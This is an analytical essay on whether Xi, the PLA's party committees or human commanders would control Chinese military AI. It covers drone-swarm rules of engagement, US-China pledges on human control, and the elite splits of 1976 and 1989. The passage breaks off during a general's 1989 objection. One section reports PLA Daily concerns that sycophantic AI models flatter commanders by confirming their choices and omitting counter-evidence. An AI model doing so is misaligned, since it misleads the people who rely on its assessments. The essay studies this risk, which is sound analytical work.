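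The commission also now has fewer members to advise Xi. It had 11 members until 2017, including the commanders of the navy, air force and missile force. By October 2025 only four of its present seven seats were filled. Lim argues in a later article, *中央軍事委員会に起きている「異変」* (2025), that so few people can hardly gather information, weigh it, make decisions and manage the army efficiently, especially as the bureaucracy beneath them has grown. The investigation of vice-chairman Zhang Youxia in January 2026 left Xi with even fewer generals to consult.

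The best reply is that a chairman can control things without following all of them. He can choose the people in important posts, look closely at a few matters and punish anyone he catches hiding something. Others will then try to guess what he wants, because they do not know where he will look next. Xi has put effort into this. Kou counted 21 public visits by Xi to military and armed police units between December 2012 and March 2016. Xi also put Zhong Shaojun, a long-serving aide with no military career, in charge of the commission's General Office, which manages its internal flow of information. Lim treats the appointment as evidence of personal control, but it also eased the problem he describes, since at least one person handling the paperwork owed his career to Xi rather than to the generals.

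Snape also argues that the shrinking commission has not left Xi helpless. The reforms gave the theatre commands more responsibility for turning his orders into military plans, so he may need less expertise in Beijing than earlier chairmen did. This helps him carry out decisions, but it is less helpful when he is still making them and needs somebody to tell him that a plan is bad.

These replies are strong where an officer might knowingly defy the chairman, since a theatre commander who sent the drones out against orders would know he was risking his career. They are weaker where nobody means to disobey. The engineer who decides how certain the software must be before it treats a ship as hostile may see this as a routine technical choice. Unless he or a superior recognises it as a major question and refers it upward, the chairman will have approved a weapon without knowing how readily it attacks.

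## The case that military AI would answer to the party's organs

Another view is that the PLA's party committees, and the political commissars who lead them, would control military AI. A committee of party members decides the major questions in each unit, including the unit of the engineer who sets how certain the software must be before it attacks. A chairman in Beijing can read only a fraction of what the army reports to him, but the party has members in every brigade, and some of them may work a few doors from the engineer and can ask him what he is doing. This view also fits the army's doctrine that command belongs to the party and not to any one person in it.

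### How a brigade decides

A US Army paper, *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes how the party works inside China's ground forces. Brigades and the larger group armies they belong to each have a party committee, a political commissar and a political department that does the commissar's administrative work. Battalions and companies each have a more junior political instructor and a smaller party body. Platoons have a party group but no political officer.

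The commissar is the secretary of the brigade's party committee, and the commander is his deputy there. Outside the committee they have equal authority. They should agree on major decisions, but the committee votes on these and both must accept the result. When the brigade plans an attack, the staff draft the plan, the committee reviews it, the commissar approves it for the party and the commander gives final approval. In an American brigade, the staff would also draft the plan, but the commander alone would approve it.

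The commander and commissar may be equal only formally, for the most part. Wortzel, a retired American colonel and former military attaché in Beijing, argues in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) that the commissar tends to dominate because he controls promotions, awards and the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. The commissar also answers to the commissar one level up and reports on the commander's loyalty, but the commander doesn't evaluate the commissar.

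To explain the system to American readers, the US Army paper redraws an American brigade on Chinese lines. The lawyers, personnel officers and counterintelligence staff move to the commissar's side, while intelligence, operations and communications stay with the commander. In a brigade that used AI, the commander's staff would therefore run the software, and the commissar's staff would manage the careers and monitor the loyalty of the people running it. The commissar could probably remove an operator he distrusted, but he would have to ask the commander's staff what the software had done.

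A brigade that received a program for picking targets out of drone video would probably treat the decision to rely on it in battle as a major question, so its party committee would vote on it. A routine software update probably wouldn't reach the committee, even if it changed which vehicles the program marked as hostile. Like the chairman, the committees would probably not review technical choices that nobody recognised as important.

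Some of this evidence predates Xi's reorganisation of the army, as the US Army paper relies heavily on Chinese regulations and handbooks from 1995 to 2004. Wortzel also found that a 2015 PLA manual on mobile ground operations does not discuss commissars. Its editors may have taken the political side for granted, or commissars may matter less in battle than the regulations imply.

The PLA modelled its commissars on the Soviet army's, but the Soviets eventually reduced their own commissars' power. According to Wortzel, the early Soviet commissars watched over former tsarist officers whom the party distrusted, but by the end of the Second World War political officers worked mostly on propaganda and morale. China kept its commissars equal in rank to commanders, and Wortzel sees no debate there about giving them up.

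### When the committee cannot meet

In an emergency, either the commander or the political officer of a PLA unit may make a decision alone, and the party committee reviews it afterwards. This is a sensible compromise with most weapons, since a commander under fire can shoot back immediately and explain the decision later. It works less well with autonomous weapons, because software that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat may repeat the mistake many times before the committee can punish the commander and correct the settings.

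The exception also gives a great deal of power to whoever is in charge at that moment. If the commander is killed, either the political officer or the deputy commander may take over, and according to the US Army paper, their personalities and experience would probably decide which. The PLA generally requires its political officers to have led a platoon or company first, but that experience would help a political officer direct an infantry attack more than it would help him judge a targeting program.

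Units also come under a different party committee when they go to war. In peacetime a navy drone unit works under the navy's party committees. Under the military's 2020 regulations on party work, a theatre command's party committee directs units from the services while they carry out battle tasks for it. This should stop the navy's committees from issuing rival orders during a battle. But the drones would arrive with software that navy officers had tested and set up. The theatre's committee would have immediate authority over the drones, but it could take days to learn how they behave, and only if someone on the committee knew what to look for.

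### What PLA authors say about machines

In 2025 two PLA officers, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng, wrote a 30-page study called "Influence of Unmanned Warfare on Political Work and Our Responses". Political work is the PLA's term for what commissars do, including indoctrination, discipline and propaganda against the enemy. The US Army's China Landpower Studies Center published a translation in 2026. Bill Gertz's *중국, 군을 첨단 드론 전력으로 전환 중* (2026), a column in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, summarises the study. Zhao and Zhang expect unmanned warfare to become a main form of combat, and they want the whole army to prepare for it while the party keeps control of operations.

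The study's proposals mostly concern people. Zhao and Zhang want troops to put victory above their own lives, a traditional aim of political work. Drones don't need to be persuaded of this, so as they do more of the fighting, a commissar who wants to be sure his unit will behave as the party wishes has to know about settings, access codes and updates as well as morale.

Zhao and Zhang would also bring many civilians into the war. Gertz reports that manufacturers' technicians would join combat units, volunteers would help with drone reconnaissance and intelligence analysis, and technology firms would quickly build new weapons. Civilian drones and self-driving vehicles could go to the front after minor changes. This would extend the party's reach into industry, but it would also put technicians in the brigades who might understand the machines better than anyone on the party committee.

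Gertz presents the study as evidence that China plans to kill enemy generals with drones. But in the sentence he quotes, Zhao and Zhang describe such attacks as likely to come from China's adversaries. This suggests they were at least partly writing about how to protect Chinese commanders and scientists.

The party's reluctance to put a machine in charge is clearest in an experiment disclosed in May 2024. A team led by Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, built an "AI commander" that imitates human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. It had supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that the team kept it strictly inside the laboratory, and attributes this to the doctrine that the party commands the gun, under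 which only the party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the army.

This is good evidence that the PLA does not want software in its top command posts. It is weaker evidence for control by the committees, because Chen names the commission, which the chairman leads. The ban also seems to apply mainly at the top. Chen adds that drones and robot dogs in forward units are getting more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command at headquarters.

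The National Defense University's 2020 textbook *Science of Military Strategy* also ties AI to the party's absolute leadership. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the textbook as a plan to speed up decisions at the centre rather than delegate authority. He suggests that the PLA may filter a system's training data or answers for political reliability, and that senior leaders could use AI to follow operations in detail. Mayer is a doctoral student in business administration and his paper is short, so these suggestions need better evidence. But Wortzel, drawing on Xi's speeches, similarly thinks Xi wants officers to carry out central orders with the help of automated systems rather than interpret their superiors' intent. If so, AI would help the party's top leaders much more than its brigade committees.

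The PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper, doesn't give the party committees the final decision over AI either. Lim notes that it reserves that decision for the human commander, more for professional reasons than political ones.

### Committees and machine speed

Larry Wortzel also made the best-known objection to party control of AI weapons. In a December 2024 journal article described by The Washington Times (2025), he argued that having commissars equal to commanders already makes fast joint operations difficult. He expects this to get worse as AI systems require quick decisions far from headquarters. Joshua Arostegui, an American specialist on the PLA, told the newspaper that American and allied forces could gain a decisive advantage in speed if they let forward systems act more freely while political oversight and ethical reviews slowed Chinese units.

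If a committee needs 20 minutes to meet, hear the evidence and vote, a warship sailing at 30 knots will move ten nautical miles in that time. The drones may have to search for it again, and the attack may no longer be possible by the time the committee votes.

The US Army paper also expects the need for agreement to slow decisions, and advises American forces to lengthen the delay by causing confusion. It acknowledges that the PLA has rules meant to reduce the problem and is studying whether AI could speed up its decisions. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has seen a modern PLA committee handle a fast battle, and Wortzel, Arostegui and the US Army paper all rely on Chinese documents. But some Chinese officers share the worry. Writers in the PLA Daily complained in October 2026 that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to ask permission level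 by level, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

The party doesn't need equally fast decisions for every weapon. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and the party may well accept slower decisions about using them. But Wortzel finds that PLA authors writing about conventional battles push hard for autonomous weapons and for AI that shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. He worries that in a crisis an adversary could misjudge which decisions Chinese leaders had kept for people.

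The party could save time by letting commanders decide alone more often, but its committees would then control less. The other way is for a committee to deliberate before the battle, approve rules of engagement that set out when, where and against whom a unit may use force, and let the unit act within them. Chinese writers have long given people a role at this stage. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises an article by a PLA naval researcher who argued that people would remain essential to unmanned operations in development, planning and execution. Another PLA article it covers predicts that command systems will be "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person watches the machine and can step in but doesn't approve each action.

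### A swarm with rules approved in advance

The PLA is interested in weapons that could work this way. The Decoder reports that the procurement notices studied by Probasco and her colleagues include requests for swarms that would find and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own. *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in The Diplomat, examines PLA-linked research on swarms for urban combat, possibly in Taiwan, that could strike with little human oversight. These requests and research projects don't prove that such swarms are in service.

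Chinese officers have also described how advance permission works for human troops. In November 2026 Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute wrote about Delta, the software Ukrainian units use to share information on targets. According to DroneXL, they said troops could strike without asking again if the target was in their assigned area and a superior had delegated the authority beforehand. An engineer could write both conditions into a drone's software.

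Suppose that, in the earlier example of 80 drones sent against ships near Taiwan, the party committee of the Eastern Theatre Command meets at noon to approve the drones' rules of engagement. The drones may attack between midnight and six in the morning, inside a marked area of sea. They may attack only ships that the software identifies as enemy warships with at least 95 per cent confidence, and they must return if they lose radio contact for 20 minutes. The committee argues for two hours and then votes in favour.

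At 2.14 that night the swarm finds a ship, identifies it as an enemy warship with 96 per cent confidence and attacks eleven seconds later. The committee's members may all be asleep, but their vote decided whether the drones would attack. If they had set the confidence limit at 97 per cent, the drones would have left the ship alone. The committee's slowness did no harm here because it had finished its work twelve hours earlier.

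The members would have controlled the attack only as far as they understood the rules. In an invented example, the area contains 10 enemy warships and 50 ferries and fishing boats. Tests suggest that the swarm would attack seven warships and one civilian vessel with the limit at 95 per cent, and nine warships and six civilian vessels with the limit at 80 per cent. A committee that saw these figures could decide whether hitting two more warships justified hitting five more civilian vessels. If it saw only a sentence allowing attacks on "confirmed enemy warships", the engineer or staff officer who defined "confirmed" would already have made that decision.

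Control would therefore pass to whoever approves the rules, and partly to whoever drafts them if the approvers don't understand the details. Anyone who can change the rules during the operation would also have control. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire at three in the morning, the drones would keep attacking until six unless someone with the authority and a working radio link stopped them. Wortzel points out that such automated systems are open to cyberattack, so an enemy might be able to change the rules too.

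Another idea from the PLA Daily would make advance approval harder to manage. In their October article, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin proposed that a frontline unit's authority should widen automatically under a sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They were writing about human units. In a drone swarm, the software itself might detect the threat, for instance from a radar signal that looks like an incoming missile, and would then widen its own authority to attack. The committee would have agreed to this in advance, but a false alarm could trigger it.

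DroneXL adds that Shi and Zhao wanted strategic and campaign-level operations to stay under central command. An attack on ships near Taiwan could start a war, so the commission would most likely set the main limits and leave details such as the hours of the attack to the theatre's committee.

### Whether a committee can refuse

Committees could check the chairman only if they could refuse an order, and the party's rules give them little room to do so. Under the party charter, a lower party organisation that thinks a higher one's decision does not suit its own circumstances may ask for a change. If the higher organisation insists, the lower one must carry out the decision and may not disagree in public, though it may still report the matter to the next level up.

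For a brigade, all those higher levels lead to the commission. The commissars' separate reporting line and the army's system of discipline inspectors also end there. Only a committee directly below the commission, such as a theatre's, could try to appeal past it, presumably to the party's Central Committee, which Xi also leads as general secretary. Such an appeal might mean more if the general secretary and the commission's chairman were different people, as they were for much of the 1980s.

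Political officers have no special protection if they fall out with the chairman. In November 2024 the authorities announced an investigation of Admiral Miao Hua, who sat on the commission and was the army's most senior political officer. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, finds that Xi's purges have made it professionally and personally risky to depart from existing policy. The finding concerns how the PLA learns from foreign wars, but refusing an order would surely be more dangerous than drawing an unwelcome lesson from the war in Ukraine.

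Officers were cautious even before the latest purges. In 2022 a leading PLA journal published an article by four of them on mission command, the Western practice of giving subordinates a goal and letting them choose how to reach it. Wortzel thinks they quoted Engels, Mao and Xi to protect themselves from party criticism. If officers need that protection to praise a foreign style of command in a journal, a committee is unlikely to vote against an order from Beijing.

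The committees are much better at controlling the officers below them. A brigade commander who wanted to launch drones without permission would have to persuade his commissar to go along or hide the launch from him, and the commissar can report to headquarters on his own. The same arrangement makes it hard for the two to resist an order from above, because each would have to trust the other not to report him.

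A brigade ordered to attack a ship it believed to be a ferry could still delay by asking for clarification, requesting a change or calling another meeting. The crew might also hesitate. Such delays would not amount to a right to refuse, but they would give the people who issued the order time to reconsider.

A swarm could remove much of that delay. If the commission could send new rules straight to the drones, its order would not have to pass through the brigade's committee, commissar or crew. The brigade would keep its part in the decision only if the software were built not to accept new rules until someone there had confirmed them, for example with separate codes held by the commander and the commissar. No published Chinese rule is known to require this.

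## The case that human commanders would keep the decision

When Chinese officers write about who should control military AI, they usually say the commander should decide, and they mention the party much less often. They argue that software can sort sensor data, draft options and save time, but that a human commander should make the final choice because only a person can bear responsibility for a war. The PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, has published this argument for years. In November 2026 a US cabinet member said that Xi and President Trump had agreed on something similar.

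### The PLA Daily's position

For an article published in August 2026, Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily pieces from between January 2018 and June 2026. He narrowed them to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, and searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted a piece as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person must approve each action.

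Nobody labelled the articles by hand, so the method could presumably also count an article that only described American practice. Lim says the counts measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and do not replace a close reading of each article.

He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold rise. Over the same period, the newspaper's articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share that affirmed the commander's authority grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, almost as large an increase as in those affirming the commander's authority. The PLA Daily's writers therefore seem to have become little more insistent on this point since 2018, even as the technology improved.

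The articles Lim describes do allow a commander to give an autonomous weapon limited freedom to act, as long as he can still step in. Their justification for human control is mostly about responsibility. According to one article from 2025, AI cannot settle who holds command, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

That argument doesn't show that a commander should approve each attack himself, because he can be blamed for an attack he didn't control. An officer who released a swarm at midnight could still face a tribunal for an attack its software chose while he slept. The PLA Daily would need a further argument, for instance that the officer would judge better than the software.

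Lim also found that operational terms in the articles, such as the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, outnumbered the language of party control by well over 20 to one. The ratio is weak evidence that the army wants professional officers rather than party committees to control AI, because articles about fighting naturally mention commanders and battlefields. Lim also warns against reading too much into it, since professional duty and party control are not separate in the PLA. ORCA's *Xi Jinping's Control over the PLA* describes major commentaries in the newspaper that open with a paragraph on the party's absolute leadership, and calls those openings nominal. If officers can write such paragraphs out of habit, leaving them out may not mean much either.

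### What an official newspaper can show

Nothing appears in the PLA Daily without official permission, so readers cannot tell from its articles what officers privately think. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the army's commitment, because it has kept authorising the same position for more than eight years, even as its enthusiasm for AI grew. He is equally cautious about what the newspaper omits. It never mentions that frightened officers might feed false reports into military AI, but that may only mean that nobody is allowed to print it.

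It is unclear how strongly the commitment binds the commission. Letting software take command would contradict hundreds of the commission's own articles, but the party has moved away from collective leadership without ever announcing it.

The commission that publishes the newspaper also answers to Xi, who would be unlikely to allow hundreds of articles on commanders' authority if he thought they challenged his own. Lim suggests that by defending the commander's role, the writers are also defending professional officers against both algorithms and politicians. That may be true, but the articles are so general that Xi, as "commander-in-chief" of the joint operations centre, can count himself among the commanders they defend.

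### Whether the commander would really decide

A commander who has the right to decide may still let software decide for him. The PLA Daily's June 2026 article on AI sycophancy describes one way this could happen. Developers train models partly on human feedback, and people tend to reward answers they like, so a model can learn to agree with its user. Liu reports that the authors feared such models would confirm choices a commander had already made and leave out the alternatives. AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento* adds that they expected people to check the output less, which could weaken a commander's independent judgement without his noticing.

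Suppose an officer suspects that a ferry is carrying troops and asks an AI model for an assessment. A sycophantic model might list the ferry's unusual route and the military trucks seen at the dock, and omit the 300 passengers who bought tickets. The article proposes that models present their main assumptions, the evidence against them and other possible explanations. It also proposes that developers test models under pressure before deployment, and that units compare several models and keep people supervising them. The article is not evidence that any PLA unit follows these proposals.

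Commanders may also trust a machine too much when it disagrees with them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits set out which decisions people must make (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

An American case shows both the value of a human check and how easily it can fail. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, says that an officer took a second look just before the operation and only then discovered that a chatbot had helped write the intelligence report. A person had been in the loop throughout, but he could not allow for the software's errors until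 he knew it had been used.

The PLA Daily has also printed articles that are less reassuring about the commander's role. One, published on 24 October 2026 and titled *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the timing and trend of military intelligentization"), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. Engels was writing about methods of war, so the quotation does not contradict the promise that commanders decide. But if commanders have to fight at machine speed, they may have little time to use their authority.

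A month later Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, complained in the same newspaper that some units had received new equipment but still planned operations from old experience and habit. He wanted officers to learn how data and algorithms drive a battle, and he did not repeat the assurance that the commander has the final word. His complaint is in tension with the newspaper's usual argument for human command, which relies on the value of a commander's experience.

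Officers would find it easier to overrule software if they knew how it fails. In July 2026 a team at the National University of Defense Technology proposed rebuilding a course on AI around drone combat, because the existing lessons were too far from real operations. According to Tiền Phong, students would train a simulated group of drones to surround a valuable target, and set AI programs against each other on maps the students had designed. They would also learn that skewed data, changes in the environment and cyberattacks can mislead AI, and discuss the legal and ethical limits of autonomous weapons. The team's guiding principle is that AI only assists and a person gives the final command.

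The university has taught the course since 2022, but to postgraduates in engineering subjects other than AI. It may produce people who can explain a program's faults to a commander, but it will not reach the long-serving infantry brigade commanders who now have to decide whether to trust a target list.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

China has also promised other governments that humans will keep control. When Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, the two affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not settle, for example, how far software might filter the warnings a leader would act on.

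Neither government did much to fill in the details. A year later, Breaking Defense (2025) published a commentary urging Trump and Xi to have their officials work out how to implement and verify the agreement. In May 2026 CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, urged Trump to reaffirm it and pass the subject to experts. Verification would be hard in any case, because satellites can photograph missile silos, but a rule that a person must approve a launch may exist only in software and written procedures. According to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, outsiders don't know which AI models the PLA uses.

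Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second statement is much narrower, since it would let AI act alone in minor military actions.

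The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. It also reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relations, but it did not mention military AI or an agreement about it. During his White House visit on 24 September, Xi had already called for people to keep control of AI technology, according to Xinhua.

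VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump told the American network NBC only that he and Xi thought some minimal restrictions would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Xinhua's reports of such meetings are short and selective, and Xi would have given up little by agreeing to a principle that his army's newspaper prints three times a week. But an oral understanding that only one side has described is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the 2024 statement, which covered less but Chinese state media still cite.

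Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has said what counts as a major action, how much a person must take part, or how anyone would check. The word "involved" could cover both an officer who studies each target for ten minutes and one who presses a button to release a swarm for the night. Bessent's other phrase, that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved, would require a person at the start but perhaps not afterward.

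The United States and China don't share a vocabulary for settling this. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and security. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the experts decided each side would write its own glossary so that the other could see what it meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the Americans did not use.

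China has been cautious about wider commitments too. At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, its delegate presented the idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". But neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### Which human?

Even a precise, binding rule that people must decide would not determine who in China controls military AI. Almost none of these statements name a person or body.

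| Statement | What it covers | Who must decide or take part |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily articles counted by Lim | Operations that use AI | The human commander |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Humans |
| Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | "Major military actions" | "A human being" |
| Xi in Shenzhen, by Xinhua's account | AI in general | Humans |
| Doctrine behind the limits on the "AI commander", by Chen's account | Mobilising the army | The Central Military Commission |

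In the example of the swarm of 80 drones near Taiwan, Xi could order the attack from the joint operations centre. The theatre command's party committee could vote for it, or the drone unit's commander could launch it with advance permission. A theatre commander could also launch it after Xi had told him not to, which would amount to mutiny. All four launches would satisfy Bessent's formula, because a human being would have been involved each time.

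The chairman can also have full control without a person deciding on each attack. If Xi approved a swarm that selected its own targets for six hours, the party's rules would have worked as intended, but no person would have chosen the ships it hit.

Lebanon24 (2026) summarises an article about the United States by Theo Lipsky, an American army officer who teaches at West Point. Lipsky separates the problem of making a country's army obey the state from the problem of making AI follow human aims and values. He compares the American constitution with the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, and finds that Anthropic's concentrates on values and lacks the constitution's strict division of powers. He suggests either giving military AI clear instructions based on the constitution, the law and military policy, or training special models on such rules from the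 start.

Chinese engineers who tried either approach would soon need to know whose orders the model should prioritize if the leadership split. No published rule appears to settle that question.

The one entry in the table that names a body, the commission, does not help with this either. It rules out a decision by a machine or by a general acting alone, but the commission acts under the chairman.

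### Commanders as a limit on the chairman

Defenders of human command can reply that how many people have to take part matters more than which person decides. A leader who needs thousands of officers to fight a war has to worry that they may refuse, delay, or ask for the order in writing because they expect to answer for it later. He would be much freer if he could fight it with software and a few technicians. A rule that keeps a responsible person at each stage would therefore restrain him, even if nobody had written it for that purpose.

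The more officers an illegal order has to pass through, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If ten officers each have a 10 per cent chance of refusing and decide independently, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one refuses. With only one officer, the chance is 10 per cent.

Real officers, however, do not decide independently. They read the same newspapers and watch the same colleagues disappear, so if one is too frightened to refuse an order, the others probably are too. A refusal might then be little more likely with ten officers than with one. The chairman can also replace an officer who refuses, unless the delay would make the order pointless.

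The rule also permits using far fewer people. Eighty piloted aircraft need at least 80 pilots, each of whom might turn back. A swarm of 80 drones might need only one operator to keep a human in the loop, so it could remain under "human control" even though nearly all the people who could have refused would be gone.

The remaining commanders' ability to limit Xi also depends on how much they may decide for themselves. PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, which on paper gives them some freedom. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* finds that Xi's concentration of decisions in the chairman's hands and his insistence on strict party discipline work against it. When Xi removed two of his most senior and experienced generals in January 2026, the official explanations included undermining the chairman responsibility system, according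 to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026). Commanders who read those explanations will probably be careful about how they use their final authority.

Professional pride might still make officers speak up. ORCA thinks Xi controls the army partly through what the American political scientist Samuel Huntington called "objective control", which means keeping officers busy perfecting their military skills. Officers trained this way may well warn Xi that an attack would fail, or that the software cannot distinguish a ferry from a warship. They are less likely to refuse an order on the grounds that he has broken the party's rules, since objective control gives soldiers autonomy in their profession in return for staying out of politics.

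Independent commanders would not always make war less likely. If Xi agreed to a ceasefire but a theatre commander thought he was about to win, the commander might continue the drone attacks.

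## Whom the army obeyed when leaders disagreed, and what the rules say now

An officer told to obey the party has to work out who speaks for it. That has been in doubt at the top three times since Mao died: in 1976, in 1989 and from 2002 to 2004. Soldiers should have followed whoever held the chairmanship if command of the army comes with that office, or waited for a vote if it belongs to the party's collective organs. They may also have followed the leader they respected most, whatever post he held.

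### October 1976: an arrest without a vote

Mao died on 9 September 1976 as chairman of both the party and its military commission, and both posts stood empty for four weeks. The four remaining members of the Standing Committee were evenly split. Hua Guofeng, the premier and the party's first vice-chairman, and the old marshal Ye Jianying opposed Zhang Chunqiao and Wang Hongwen. Zhang, Wang, Mao's widow Jiang Qing and the propagandist Yao Wenyuan made up the Gang of Four, radicals who had risen during the Cultural Revolution.

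Hua could probably have outvoted the Gang of Four in the wider Politburo. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, counts at least six votes for him there against the Gang's four. But the losers might have appealed to the Central Committee. Nikita Khrushchev survived this way in 1957, when most of the Soviet party's top body tried to remove him. The Soviet defence minister flew Central Committee members to Moscow in military aircraft, and they sided with Khrushchev. One of Hua's allies reminded another of this while they were discussing whether to call a meeting. Chen Yun, the veteran economic specialist, reviewed the Chinese Central Committee's membership and concluded that Hua's side could not be sure of winning a vote there.

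Hua therefore chose force, and on 6 October the leaders' bodyguards, under Wang Dongxing, arrested all four. The army stood ready to support the arrests but made none of them. Ye told a senior general to stay by the telephone and keep control of the services. Troops from the Beijing garrison helped seize the central radio and television stations, and an officer from the Beijing Military Region led the occupation of the party's newspaper. The Politburo met that night, after the arrests, and made Hua chairman of both the party and the commission.

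Hua's authority to order the arrests came from his rank as first vice-chairman, and Ye told him it would have been difficult to act without his consent. But no party rule allowed a first vice-chairman to arrest half the Standing Committee. Jiang Qing wrote to Hua from custody that she did not know whether the Central Committee had made this decision. It had not, and Ye called the arrests an exceptional method that the party would never use again.

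*"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited* goes further and argues that Hua's side usurped power by military force, while the Gang sought it through legitimate procedures. Torigian also finds that the Gang was not planning a coup. But the claim about legitimate procedures is too generous, because official histories record that Wang Hongwen had opened an office without the Politburo's approval to receive reports from the provinces.

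Wang Dongxing could have stopped the arrests by refusing, since his guards carried them out. Ye could probably have stopped them too, because Hua would hardly have taken the risk without the army's support. Zhang Chunqiao should also have had some influence over the army, since he headed its General Political Department and was political commissar of both the Nanjing Military Region and the Shanghai garrison. But he had never led troops, and when he got the first of these jobs he asked his daughter who would listen if he went there to give a talk. After his arrest, some of his allies in Shanghai wanted to fight with the city's militia. They gave up within days, when one of their leaders pointed out that they did not control the army.

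Hua's new title did not give him much control over the army either. Deng returned to work in July 1977. At the army's anniversary celebration on 1 August, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on the stage and the whole crowd stood and applauded. The party leadership issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, which staff officers mocked. Applauding Deng was much less serious than taking orders from him, but in 1981 he replaced Hua as chairman of the commission.

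### The charter change of 1987

The 1982 party charter required the commission's chairman to be a member of the Standing Committee. By 1987 Deng was 83 and wanted to leave the committee without giving up command of the army. Just before that autumn's party congress, the Los Angeles Times' *Reforms Supported as China Prepares for a Party Congress* reported that the leadership was revising the charter partly to let him do so.

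The congress removed the requirement. The new Standing Committee consisted of Zhao Ziyang, Li Peng, Qiao Shi, Hu Qili and Yao Yilin, according to *The 13th National Congress*. Deng was no longer a member but stayed on as chairman of the commission. Zhao was now general secretary but only first vice-chairman of the commission, so the head of the party ranked below Deng in military matters. Snape writes that the change allowed leaders to share power more broadly but made the chain of command between party and army less certain.

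### May and June 1989

The uncertainty mattered less two years later, when students occupied Tiananmen Square and crowds across Beijing supported them. On 17 May 1989, at a meeting in his home, Deng decided to impose martial law. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reports that most of the Standing Committee thought this a terrible idea. Zhao refused to enforce the decision but accepted that it was Deng's to make, and said it was better to have a decision. The next day Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the commission, passed the order on to the generals.

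On 2 June Deng gathered six party elders and three members of the Standing Committee who agreed with him, and they agreed on a plan to clear the square within two days, according to Probe International (2025). He therefore had the support of a majority of the five-member committee, despite the doubts its members had in May. On the night of 3 June troops fought their way into the centre of the city and killed at least several hundred people.

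Deng gave the order as chairman, but his authority didn't come only from that office. The secret resolution of 1987 let him intervene in the Standing Committee's decisions, and older generals saw him as a natural leader because he had led troops in the revolution. The army's obedience in 1989 therefore can't show whether it was following his office or his prestige.

Several people could have refused the order. Zhao refused to enforce it and lost his post. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals appealed for a peaceful solution, but none of them commanded troops. Many in the party hoped that an emergency session of the National People's Congress would end the crisis, but the legislature never held one. The best-known refusal by a serving commander came from Major General Xu Qinxian, who led the 38th Group Army in the province next to Beijing.

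### What Xu Qinxian said

Xu was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones when his headquarters telephoned on 18 May. That afternoon, leaders of the Beijing Military Region told him to bring 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May. He asked which weapons they should carry and was told to include heavy machine guns. Xu objected that the protests were a political matter and that the police could handle them. If the leadership had to use the army, he said, it should keep the troops in the suburbs as a deterrent. He warned that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowds, and that an officer who carried out such an order might become a "sinner of history".

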